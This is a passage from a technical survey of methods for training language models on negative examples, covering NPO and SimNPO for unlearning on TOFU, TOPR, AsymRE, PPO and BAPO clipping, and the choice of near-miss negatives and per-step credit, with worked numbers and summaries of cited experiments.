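The multiplier starts at 1, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, and fades as the response becomes less likely.

| Ratio r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

NPO measures a response's probability relative to the reference model, so at first it pushes down even long responses at full strength, which an unlikelihood penalty on the whole response doesn't do.

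A small β removes most of the fading. As β goes to zero, the loss minus the constant (2/β)·log 2 approaches log r, and the gradient approaches that of gradient ascent. Someone who reports that NPO collapsed may have set β too low.

NPO has no optimum either, even though its loss has a lower limit. The loss approaches zero as r does, so the policy keeps moving, but more and more slowly. Zhang and colleagues prove the rate for logistic regression with two classes, assuming there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and the examples overlap little. They measure distance from the starting model by the change in its outputs on the forget examples. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

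When an unwanted answer is already rare, 1,000 steps of size 1 lower its logit by about 1,000 under gradient ascent, 53 under NPO with β = 0.1, and 7.6 under NPO with β = 1. After 10,000 steps, the logit has fallen by about 10,000, 76 and 9.9, respectively. The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, so experiments are needed to tell whether NPO is slow enough there.

### The TOFU experiments

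The main test was TOFU, the set of invented author biographies mentioned earlier. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 profiles, each with 20 questions and answers, and invented the facts so that no model could already have been trained on them. The task is to fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then make it behave as if it had never been trained on some of them. None of the methods they tried did this effectively.

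The target is a model retrained without the chosen authors. For each question, the evaluation divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct one, adjusting for length. The ratio is low when a model has learned the answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test of whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned and retrained models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

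They used Llama-2-7B-chat, trained each method for ten epochs with five random seeds, and compared the methods at the epoch where each had its best forget quality. This favors gradient ascent, whose results deteriorated quickly after the peak.

| Share of authors to forget | Which methods exceeded 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | NPO and some baselines |
| 5% | only versions of NPO |
| 10% | of the methods that largely kept their utility, only NPO with a loss on the retained data |
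| 20% and 30% | only NPO with a loss on the retained data |
| 50% | none at the default weights; NPO reached about 0.001 |

The 1% task has only 40 questions, so the test has little power to tell two models apart. This may be partly why several methods passed.

When the model had to forget 50% of the authors, multiplying the weight of the retained data by 5 brought NPO above 0.05 with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same at 90%. In the 10% task, however, raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forgetting, while raising it from 2 to 5 improved utility but made forgetting worse.

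Models trained with gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, made the model claim ignorance of common facts. NPO with the retained-data loss gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions. This is close to what the retrained model does, but outside a benchmark, confidently making up facts about a real person would be a poor result.

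### How NPO has held up

Most later papers find NPO gentler than gradient ascent, but they differ on whether it is gentle enough. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) examined how each method's gradients affect the text to forget and the text to keep. It found that NPO removes unwanted text less forcefully than gradient ascent but does less harm to the rest of the model, and that a smaller β weakens this protection.

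Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the reference model is the wrong baseline for weighting examples. Two responses can start with very different probabilities, but NPO gives both a multiplier of 1 at first, then reduces it according to how far each response's probability has moved from its starting value. NPO therefore pushes too hard against responses that were already unlikely and too little against those that were likely. The multiplier also has almost no effect in the earliest steps, because it is close to 1 for every example.

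Response length adds to the unevenness because r is computed over the whole response. If each token in a 50-token answer falls to 80% of its reference probability, r is about 0.000014. At β = 1, the push has almost disappeared, although the policy may still give the same answer in slightly different words. A five-token answer with the same change per token has r = 0.33 and keeps about half of its push.

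Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference. As *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) writes it, the loss is

−(2/β) log σ(−β × (average log-probability per token) − γ),

where γ is a margin. With β = 1 and γ = 0, an answer whose tokens typically have probability 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.95, while one at 0.2 gets 0.33. Fan and colleagues report better forget quality than NPO on the 5% TOFU task, with ratios closer to the retrained model's on the strongly memorised examples.

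An independent comparison supports them. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ranked eight methods on ten measures and put SimNPO first, though they note limits to the ranking procedure. They also tested the measures, and the results are a reason to treat any such ranking with caution. One popular measure, the word overlap between the model's answer and the true one, only partly separated models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

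The least favourable evidence comes from *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), which reports scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, before and after unlearning. The original model scored 58.5. After NPO it scored 43.7, barely better than the 42.6 it scored after gradient ascent combined with a retained-data loss. It scored 49.5 after SimNPO and 57.5 after RMU, which alters the model's internal representations instead of lowering the likelihood of text. NPO's good utility on TOFU evidently doesn't carry over to every task and setting, so general ability still needs to be tested even when the loss is bounded.

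A good forget quality also doesn't prove that the information is gone. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that TOFU tests only direct questions, so a model can pass while the facts remain recoverable by other means. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which just rephrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

NPO doesn't specify what the model should produce in place of an unwanted answer, but the replacements don't seem to be arbitrary. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tested models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on TOFU and found that, at every saved checkpoint, the next NPO update would make the final model's responses more likely. This is partly guaranteed, because training ended at those responses, but some updates could have moved away from them along the way. A steady direction isn't necessarily good, since the squeezing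 effect also moves probability steadily towards whatever the model already favours.

### What a strong anchor costs

Every method here makes training safer but limits its progress. In the three-action example, raising κ from 1 to 2 increases the bad action's probability from 0.067 to 0.160. In the Control Suite, DPO needed β = 20 when the policy chose continuous actions from a bell curve, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that it then learned slowly and ended with worse policies. *UPCORE* (2025) found that NPO trained very slowly and needed many more epochs to reduce the word overlap between the model's output and the text it was meant to forget.

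KL(reference‖π) also preserves the reference model's faults, because it penalises the policy for losing any behaviour the reference had. A fault goes away only if there are enough negative examples to outweigh this penalty. A weak starting model is therefore a poor reference, and training it on the positive examples first may help more than tuning κ.

Periodically replacing the reference with the improved policy lets the policy move further from the original reference, but only if the negatives are replaced too. Suppose we keep the three-action data fixed, with λ = 0.5 and κ = 2, and use each round's optimum as the next reference. The third action's probability goes from 0.30 to 0.16 and then to 0.048. In the next round its coefficient is −0.20 + 2 × 0.048 = −0.104, so the objective again has no optimum. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this in their online experiments by drawing new samples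 from each new reference.

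## Reducing the weight on negatives as the policy moves away

Drawing new samples keeps the negatives relevant, but Arnal and colleagues point out that scoring a sample can take minutes or hours when the task involves writing code, using the web or asking a person. It is faster to keep the old samples and give each negative less weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it.

### Correcting old samples with a ratio

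Weighting old samples by the importance ratio π/μ, where μ is the policy that produced them, lets them replace new ones. In the lamp example, where C's ratio fell to about 0.02, the 534 old copies of C count as about ten, which is how many a new sample would contain.

On average, this correction gives exactly the gradient that new samples would give. But its variance is high, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. Over 200 tokens, a 5% rise in each token's probability gives a ratio of about 17,000, and a 5% fall gives about 0.000035, so a single response can outweigh thousands of others. Cao and colleagues consider the method impractical for language models for this reason.

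Two common ways to limit the ratio are truncation and clipping. Truncation caps the weight, so a ratio of 17,000 counts as 1, but the example keeps its gradient. Clipping, as in the PPO algorithm, removes an example's gradient once its ratio has moved too far in the intended direction. Papers use "clipping" for both, and also for gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when its norm is too large.

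### Full weight for positives, a fading weight for negatives

Truncation doesn't help good responses that have become unlikely. If a good response is now 100 times less likely than when μ produced it, its weight is 0.01, and training hardly tries to recover it. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues proposed in March 2025, therefore applies the ratio only to the negatives. With rewards of +1 and −1, its gradient is

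(sum over good responses of ∇log π) − (sum over bad responses of min(π/μ, 1)·∇log π).

The paper presents this as one member of a family of methods that differ only in their weights.

| Method | Weight on a positive | Weight on a negative | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only training | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | no |
| Importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ | yes |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(π/μ, 1) | min(π/μ, 1) | yes |
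| TOPR | 1 | min(π/μ, 1) | yes |

When a bad response is less likely under π than under μ, multiplying ∇log π by π/μ gives ∇π/μ. Training then lowers the response's probability instead of its log-probability, so the objective has an upper limit, reached when that probability is zero.

Le Roux and colleagues prove this for a more general version in which the negative weight has a floor. The objective is bounded if the floor is zero, but any higher floor makes it unbounded whenever some rewards are negative, because the weight stops shrinking once it reaches the floor and the update becomes gradient ascent again. A floor of 0.01 only makes the divergence a hundred times slower.

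In the three-action example at λ = 0.5, the simple objective had no optimum, but TOPR has one at about (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) if μ is the mixture of good and bad examples in the data. TOPR's negative term lowers the third action's probability to 0.05, while the unlikelihood penalty with the same λ left it at 0.09. The second action's probability also drops, from 0.30 to 0.24, although that action is equally common among the good and bad examples.

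TOPR's negative term is almost the same as NPO's at β = 1. NPO's multiplier is 2r/(1 + r), which is about 2r when r is small, while TOPR's is r. In the earlier comparison of 1,000 steps against an already rare answer, NPO at β = 1 lowered the logit by 7.6, and TOPR would lower it by 6.9. The two methods differ in the denominator of r, which is the response's probability under the frozen reference in NPO and under the policy that generated it in TOPR.

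TOPR also avoids the collapse that Tian and colleagues traced to GRPO's token-by-token ratios, because TOPR's ratio covers the whole response. When one token has become very unlikely under the policy, the weight on the tokens after it falls too, unless other tokens have become more likely.

### The maths experiments

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B. The model generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and 32 to each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH. A program checked the final answers. Training made one pass over these solutions with no KL penalty and no early stopping, so the data became steadily more out of date. The paper shows most of its comparisons only as curves.

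After naive REINFORCE collapsed on GSM8K, most of the model's solutions were malformed because they didn't contain "The answer is", the phrase the marking program looked for. PPO made little progress, because most examples soon left its allowed range of ratios. DPO improved steadily but finished well below TOPR, the only one of the four methods that greatly reduced the number of malformed solutions.

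The model trained only on the correct solutions was also stable, but its accuracy was substantially lower than TOPR's. TOPR's advantage came mainly from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

Removing the wrong solutions from the positive-only run eliminated the negative term, but it also cut about a third of the data and shifted the rest towards easy problems. If the model solves one problem in 14 of 16 attempts and another in 2, the positive-only dataset contains seven times as many solutions to the first. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that this neglect of hard problems may hurt generalisation, so some of TOPR's gain may come from training more on them.

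A further experiment tested whether the truncation was necessary. Under the default settings, ordinary importance sampling did as well as TOPR, although its gradient norm kept growing. Gradient clipping at 1.0 limited the effect of this growth. With the clipping limit raised to 100 and a dataset containing 60% negatives, importance sampling made the model worse, increasing malformed solutions from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the original model. The gradient norm before clipping is therefore worth recording when testing a new negative term.

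In another experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to MATH problems and judged whether they were correct, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these judgements. The smaller model's accuracy as a judge rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, but its share of unreadable verdicts also fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%. Weighting a vote among 32 solutions by the trained model's verdicts gave 61.5% correct answers, against 56.7% with the untrained model's verdicts and 55.5% with a plain majority vote.

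### How many positives

The share of positives can be changed by choosing different examples or by changing the reward baseline. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline of c, each good example has weight 1 − c and each bad one 1 + c. If a fraction p of the examples are good, their effective share is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)).

For a dataset that is half good, a baseline of 0.7 gives weights of 0.3 and 1.7, and an effective share of 15%.

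Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% positives and one with 50%, and varied the baseline to get effective shares of positives from 1% to 100%. In both, accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The optimum on MATH was similar. Setting the share by choosing examples worked slightly but consistently better than changing the baseline.

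A positive share of 10–20% corresponds to a λ between 4 and 9, far higher than would work with the simple objective. TOPR can use such a large λ because λ sets only the starting weight of the negatives, which then fades. Keeping full weight on the positives also matters, because when there are few of them, training at first lowers the probability of most responses in the dataset, including the good ones. TOPR recovered from this, but truncated importance sampling, which also shrinks the weight on good responses that have become unlikely, didn't. The best single result from truncated importance sampling was still slightly higher than TOPR's.

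The last experiment repeated the cycle of sampling and training. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and only the first correct one went into the dataset. Random wrong solutions filled the rest of the 50,000 places. The paper calls this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. On GSM8K, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. Each of the 7,473 problems supplies at most one correct solution, so at most 15% of the dataset can be positive, which is within the best range from the previous experiment. The method helped less in the first rounds on MATH, when correct solutions were too scarce to throw away.

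### What a baseline does with old data

The baseline affects only the variance of the gradient when samples come from the current policy, but with old samples it also changes what the policy learns. Lowering the baseline by b adds b·log π to the objective for every example, good or bad. Up to a constant, this is the penalty −b·KL(μ‖π), which keeps the policy π near μ, the policy that produced the data. Yao and colleagues describe the added term as imitation of an older version of the policy.

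Cao and colleagues connect this to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, which means avoiding actions that the data cover poorly. They analyse a method that combines a KL penalty with a lowered baseline and prove that its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Without the lowered baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model could represent.

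AsymRE is Arnal and colleagues' name for REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline. The critical baseline is the average reward of the data, where λ reaches 1. With any lower baseline, training is guaranteed never to reduce the expected reward, as described earlier, but if the baseline is only slightly below the average, training can still eliminate the best response.

The earlier example of three actions with rewards 0, 0.8 and 1 shows how this happens. The data policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. Suppose each round trains until the probabilities settle, then draws new data from the resulting policy. Arnal and colleagues' formula for the limit gives:

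| Baseline | Probabilities after one round | Rounds until the best action passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.19, 0.68, 0.13) | 38 |
| 0 | (0, 0.83, 0.17) | 18 |
| 0.3 | (0, 0.91, 0.09) | 15 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | never |

With a baseline of 0.5, the expected reward rises from 0.58 to 0.80 in the first round and then stays there, because the new data never contain the best action. The threshold for the baseline in this example is 0.4. Arnal and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists, and note that a very low baseline is safe but makes learning slow.

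For language models, the average reward differs from prompt to prompt, so Arnal and colleagues subtract each prompt's own average and then apply the same shift to all prompts. This makes zero the critical shift for every prompt. They expect a shift of zero or more to sharply reduce the variety of answers and lead to severe overfitting. They tested the theory on a simulated choice among 100 options and by training Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks, and concluded that the baseline should be cautiously low for old data.

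AsymRE did modestly better than GRPO in an independent comparison. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, in one off-policy setting, AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven maths benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on four of them, including MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%), AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. These last three benchmarks are small, so the differences on them are less certain.

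The advice to keep the baseline low applies to AsymRE because its weights never fade, so its λ has to be safe for the whole run, however rare the negatives become. With TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues' best effective share of 10–20% required a higher baseline, between 0.6 and 0.8 for their half-positive dataset, where the average reward was zero. A baseline that works with TOPR therefore shouldn't be copied into plain REINFORCE.

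### How clipping stops the push

PPO multiplies each token's advantage A (its reward relative to the baseline) by its importance ratio r, and maximises

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip moves r to the nearest limit if it is outside the range. A token from a bad response has a negative A. It keeps its gradient until r falls below 1 − ε, and then the gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.20 gets no further push once it is below 0.16. If training stops at that limit each time, bringing the token down to 0.02 takes 11 rounds of new data.

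After clipping removes a token's own gradient, updates on other examples can still lower its probability through the shared parameters. Clipping also doesn't limit the weight on a bad token that has become more likely. If r is 5, the token has five times its original weight, whereas TOPR would cap the weight at 1.

The ratio and the clipping also help to balance positives against negatives. In asynchronous training, one process generates responses while another updates the model. *ASymPO* (2026) examines this setup without using the responses' probabilities under the policy that generated them. Advantages within a group add up to zero, but the losses also depend on the log-probabilities. If a good response has an average log-probability of −0.2 per token and a bad one −1.0, advantages of equal size give the bad response five times as much loss. Without a shared reference, this imbalance can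 make training unstable.

### Limits that adapt to each batch

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in GRPO with clipping. Good tokens made up a minority of the tokens and of the loss. Early in training the model makes many mistakes, and it writes longer answers to hard questions, so wrong answers contribute more tokens.

They also found that the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 block many rare good tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit after gaining only 0.2 percentage points, while one at 0.9 can never reach it. Training therefore mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely, which reduces the variety of the policy's output. Pushing down tokens that are already unlikely also reduces variety, as in the squeezing effect. In a preliminary test, raising the upper limit improved accuracy and slowed the fall in entropy. Lowering the lower limit,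 so that more unlikely bad tokens kept their gradient, reduced accuracy and made entropy fall faster.

BAPO resets both limits for each update. It starts with both low and raises the upper limit in small steps, which lets more good tokens contribute to the gradient. If the upper limit reaches its maximum, BAPO raises the lower limit, which removes the gradient from more bad tokens. It stops when good tokens make up a chosen share of the loss, or when the lower limit reaches its maximum.

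BAPO's printed formula for that share includes clipped bad tokens, which have no gradient but still have a loss value proportional to the lower limit. Raising the limit therefore increases the bad tokens' share of the loss while reducing their effect on training. An implementation that counts only tokens that still have a gradient would better match the method's purpose.

Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% on AIME 2024 and 62.5% on AIME 2025, ahead of open models of similar size. Those models were also trained differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of clipping. In a better test, Xi and colleagues trained the same model with BAPO, with ordinary clipping limits, and with only the upper limit raised, using data of different ages. BAPO did best in each case, though the paper shows these results only as curves.

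### Negatives written by another model

In TOPR's main experiments, the model trained on its own responses. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar weight on responses from a different model, Qwen3-8B. Its method, PEAR, is a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning that gives more weight to responses the model in training is likely to produce. PEAR can also push the model away from wrong answers, with a strength proportional to the whole-response ratio.

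On logic puzzles, they compared positive-only PEAR with a mixture of 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong answers, using the same total amount of data. After identical reinforcement learning, the mixture gave significantly better results, again shown only in a figure. This is a harder test than adding negatives to an existing dataset, because the negatives had to improve results more than the correct answers they replaced.

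PEAR's standard settings keep the weight from falling below e^−10, or about 0.000045. An objective with such a floor is still unbounded, by Le Roux and colleagues' proposition, but a weight that small is unlikely to do any harm in one pass over the data.

The ratio requires the probabilities the source model gave to its own responses, and a commercial model may not reveal them. PEAR replaced them with probabilities from other open models. In the positive-only version, the best substitute matched the true source on single-attempt accuracy. PEAR didn't report the same check for negatives.

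### Choosing a weight

Suppose the policy generated a bad reply when the reply's probability was 0.20, and training has since reduced that probability to 0.02. The table shows the weight each method puts on the reply's gradient, relative to gradient ascent, with the whole reply counted as a single choice.

| Method | At 0.20 | At 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 |
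| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.10 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

A lowered baseline reduces the weight on negatives by the same amount in both columns and, like gradient ascent, needs a λ that is safe from the start. With NPO at β = 0.1, the weight falls so little over a tenfold drop in the negative's probability that the method needs nearly as much monitoring as gradient ascent.

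PPO clipping suits training that collects new responses every few updates, because each batch only has to move the policy a short way. For a fixed set of the model's own responses, TOPR is the better choice, provided someone saved each response's probability when the model generated it. If people wrote the negatives, there is no sampling probability μ to divide by, so the remaining options are NPO or a per-token unlikelihood penalty.

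Negatives from another model need more care. Suppose that model gave a bad reply a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives it 0.002 before training begins. NPO starts with a weight of 1 because it compares the policy with its own starting point. It therefore pushes hard against a reply the policy would almost never give, which creates the conditions for the squeezing effect. TOPR's weight is 0.004 and unlikelihood's is 0.002, so both push against the reply only weakly.

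As with NPO, TOPR's weight can fade too quickly on long responses. Le Roux and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens, but reasoning models often write thousands. If each token in a 5,000-token answer becomes 0.1% less likely, the ratio falls to 0.007, and TOPR has practically stopped using that answer. Recording the average weight on the negatives during training helps detect this problem. If the average drops close to zero in the first few updates, the run is effectively positive-only training.

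## Choosing the negatives and the parts to penalise

Under TOPR or an unlikelihood penalty, a bad example from another model has almost no effect if the policy was never likely to produce it. Anyone assembling negatives therefore has to choose which bad examples to include, and then which parts of each one to penalise.

### Why near-misses teach more

If training removes a reply that had probability p and the others keep their proportions, each of the others grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). In the lamp example, removing C, the invented refund policy, more than doubles the chance of every other reply. Removing a reply about train times with probability 0.0001 makes each of the others 0.01% more likely. Gradient ascent would still push hard against the reply about train times, but that would mostly cause squeezing.

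A near-miss, an example that is wrong but plausible, shows the boundary between right and wrong more precisely than an obviously wrong example does. Patrick Winston made this point in a 1970 thesis on how programs learn concepts from toy blocks. A program learning what an arch is gains little from a picture of a ball, but a picture of a block resting on two pillars that touch shows that the gap between the pillars matters.

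In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained two versions of the same language model by ordinary maximum likelihood: a positive model on questions with correct answers, and a negative model on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under the negative model from its log-likelihood under the positive model and chose the option with the highest result. Neither training run lowers the likelihood of its examples, so neither can diverge. They could also vary the number of positives and negatives separately.

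The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Before training | Positives only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain came suddenly. For Mistral-7B, going from 64 to 128 negatives added nearly 15 points in only eight more updates, while doubling the number of positives added less than one point on average. The learning curve looked much the same when the untrained model replaced the positive model, so the negatives produced most of the improvement.

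Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. One near-miss for "Which substance is a compound?" was "salt water", a listed option. They also tried wrong answers to other science questions, and text from a different benchmark, such as "is playing the piano". More plausible answers helped more, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to 70%.

Training on positives had hardly lowered the likelihood of wrong options on test questions. The negative model, trained only on wrong answers, made wrong options much more likely and correct ones less likely. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the pretrained model already contained the relevant scientific knowledge, since a few hundred wrong answers could hardly have supplied it.

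Alternatively, the negative model may have learned what wrong options look like, whatever the question. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, the study's other benchmark, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and their style may make them recognisable. Mistral-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 84.7% with positives only to 96.3%. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes the same danger in search models, where generated negatives can teach a model to recognise their source instead of their faults. Training the negative model on answers without their questions would test this, but the study did not include such a run.

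The method is also hard to use for writing text. Suppose a correct answer has log-likelihoods of −5 and −9 under the positive and negative models, and a string of nonsense has −40 and −50. The differences are 4 and 10, so the nonsense scores higher. This can't happen when the method only chooses among four sensible options that someone has supplied.

### Wrong options in a medical exam

In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) used negatives to train models that write their own answers. Using questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, they compared supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers with DPO. For each question, they picked one of the three wrong options at random as DPO's rejected answer. Exact match counts only answers that reproduce the reference answer, while token F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

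| Model | Exact match, positives only | Exact match, DPO | Token F1, positives only | Token F1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 68.0% | 60.0% | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0% | 64.0% | 0.124 | 0.113 |

DPO did worse on exact match with two models and better with Llama, which had the lowest score before training. It did worse with all three on token F1, Tanna and Jindal's main measure. Each DPO figure comes from a single run and 500 test questions, so the small differences are weak evidence.

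Tanna and Jindal blame the random choice of negatives. They argue that a model with strong medical knowledge learns little from arbitrary wrong answers and needs near-misses. But Hamdan and Yuret also picked their near-misses at random from the wrong options for the same question. Tanna and Jindal didn't try harder negatives, so their explanation is untested.

DPO itself may be the cause. For Qwen, the training loss fell to 0.03 around step 400 before rising again. At β = 0.1, a pair with that loss has a log-ratio gap of about 35, so the rejected answer has become about 10¹⁵ times less likely, relative to the preferred one, than it was under the reference. Pushing the two answers that far apart risks likelihood displacement. The risk is greater with near-misses because they resemble the preferred answer, which is also what makes them informative.

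### Finding likely mistakes

The policy's own mistakes are a source of plausible negatives. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) compared several ways of training on preferences. Methods that sampled from the current policy, or lowered the likelihood of some responses, generally beat maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues argue that both kinds of method do better because they can move probability between particular responses faster.

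A model's own responses can still be too similar to pair safely, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Other researchers have tried to get harder negatives than ordinary sampling provides.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, treat preference training as maximum likelihood for a model whose probabilities depend on a total over all possible responses. They estimate that total from samples and use the samples as rejected responses. The sampling favours responses that the current policy distinguishes least well from the preferred one. They report better results than existing methods on alignment benchmarks. But a response with high probability under the policy may also be a good one, so samples chosen this way need some check on their quality.

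A good model also makes few convincing mistakes, because sound reasoning usually leads it to the right answer. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di and Han (2026) therefore train a model to produce such mistakes, using a method they call reverse reinforcement learning. The model learns to write solutions in the expected format, with steps that each look reasonable but lead to a wrong answer.

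Pei and colleagues compare each token's probability with and without an instruction to reason badly. The model writes this instruction itself, by first attempting the problem, then reading its attempt and proposing a flaw suited to it. They found that generating these instructions during training gave the most stable and effective results.

### One wrong step in ten

A near-miss solution is mostly right, so penalising all of it also penalises good work. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, and its last three steps apply the right method to a wrong number. At each step the policy chooses between a right move and a wrong one. The right move has a probability of 0.9 at every step except step seven, where it has 0.4. The chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.9⁹ × 0.4, or 15.5%.

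The table shows how this chance changes under gradient ascent on the failed solution, with updates of size 1 and separate logits for every step.

| Updates | Penalise all ten steps | Penalise only step seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 38.7% |

Penalising all ten steps helps at first, because the policy is least certain of the wrong move and so is pushed away from it most strongly. Once that move is rare, the continued damage to the other nine steps outweighs the benefit.

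A bounded penalty doesn't solve this problem. Unlikelihood training penalises probable moves most heavily, and here those are the correct moves, so a single update on all ten steps cuts the chance of success from 15.5% to 0.7%.

Positive examples can offset much of the penalty on the correct steps in a failed solution. If a correct solution contains the same nine correct steps and has the same weight as the failed one, the updates on those steps cancel, leaving only the update on step seven, the wrong one. Real solutions differ in wording and order, so the cancellation is only partial.

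### Sparing what right answers share

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this damage remains in GRPO. For each maths question, the researchers sampled eight solutions, made one update, and recorded the change in log-likelihood of the correct ones. They then reset the model and repeated the update without the penalties on wrong solutions. Without the penalties, the correct solutions gained several times as much on many questions, but gained less on some.

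The smallest gains came from questions where the wrong solutions were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution correctly picked out the primes from its list of odd numbers, but the list stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token of that solution equally.

Their remedy, NTHR, estimates how much penalising each token of a wrong solution would hold back the correct ones. For token k′, the score is

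s(k′) = Σ α(k, k′) · (h(k)·h(k′)),

where the sum runs over every token k in the correct solutions, h is the model's hidden state just before a token, and α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that pushing the token down would also hold back correct solutions. NTHR reduces or removes the penalty on tokens whose score passes a threshold, which it sets from the influence that correct solutions have on each other. In the counting example, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

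Removing the penalty from these tokens made the correct solutions gain more likelihood for every question tested. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Across five comparisons, NTHR raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the model solved 19 instead of 14. Its average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly.

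Removing all the penalties lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8% for the one model tested. About half of that drop comes from a single problem on AIME 2024. The result is weak evidence for keeping some penalties.

### Finding the step at fault

Sampling can locate a mistake directly. The policy generates several new endings from each point in a failed solution, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the value of that point. The credit or blame for a step is the change in value from before it to after it.

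In the ten-step example, the chance of finishing correctly rises from 15.5% at the start to 29% after six right steps, then falls to zero at step seven if the policy can't recover. Step seven therefore scores −0.29, while the first six steps get small positive scores and the last three get zero. Scoring one failed solution this way takes 160 sampled endings, sixteen at each of ten points, and an estimate of 29% from sixteen endings has a standard error of about 11 points.

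Setlur and colleagues used this kind of per-step credit in their 2024 paper *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*. They found that training on correct solutions alone could reinforce irrelevant or mistaken steps in those solutions. Adding incorrect solutions with per-step credit consistently improved results over positives alone, by about as much as using eight times as much synthetic data. They stress that the negatives must be constructed so that training can recover the value of each step.

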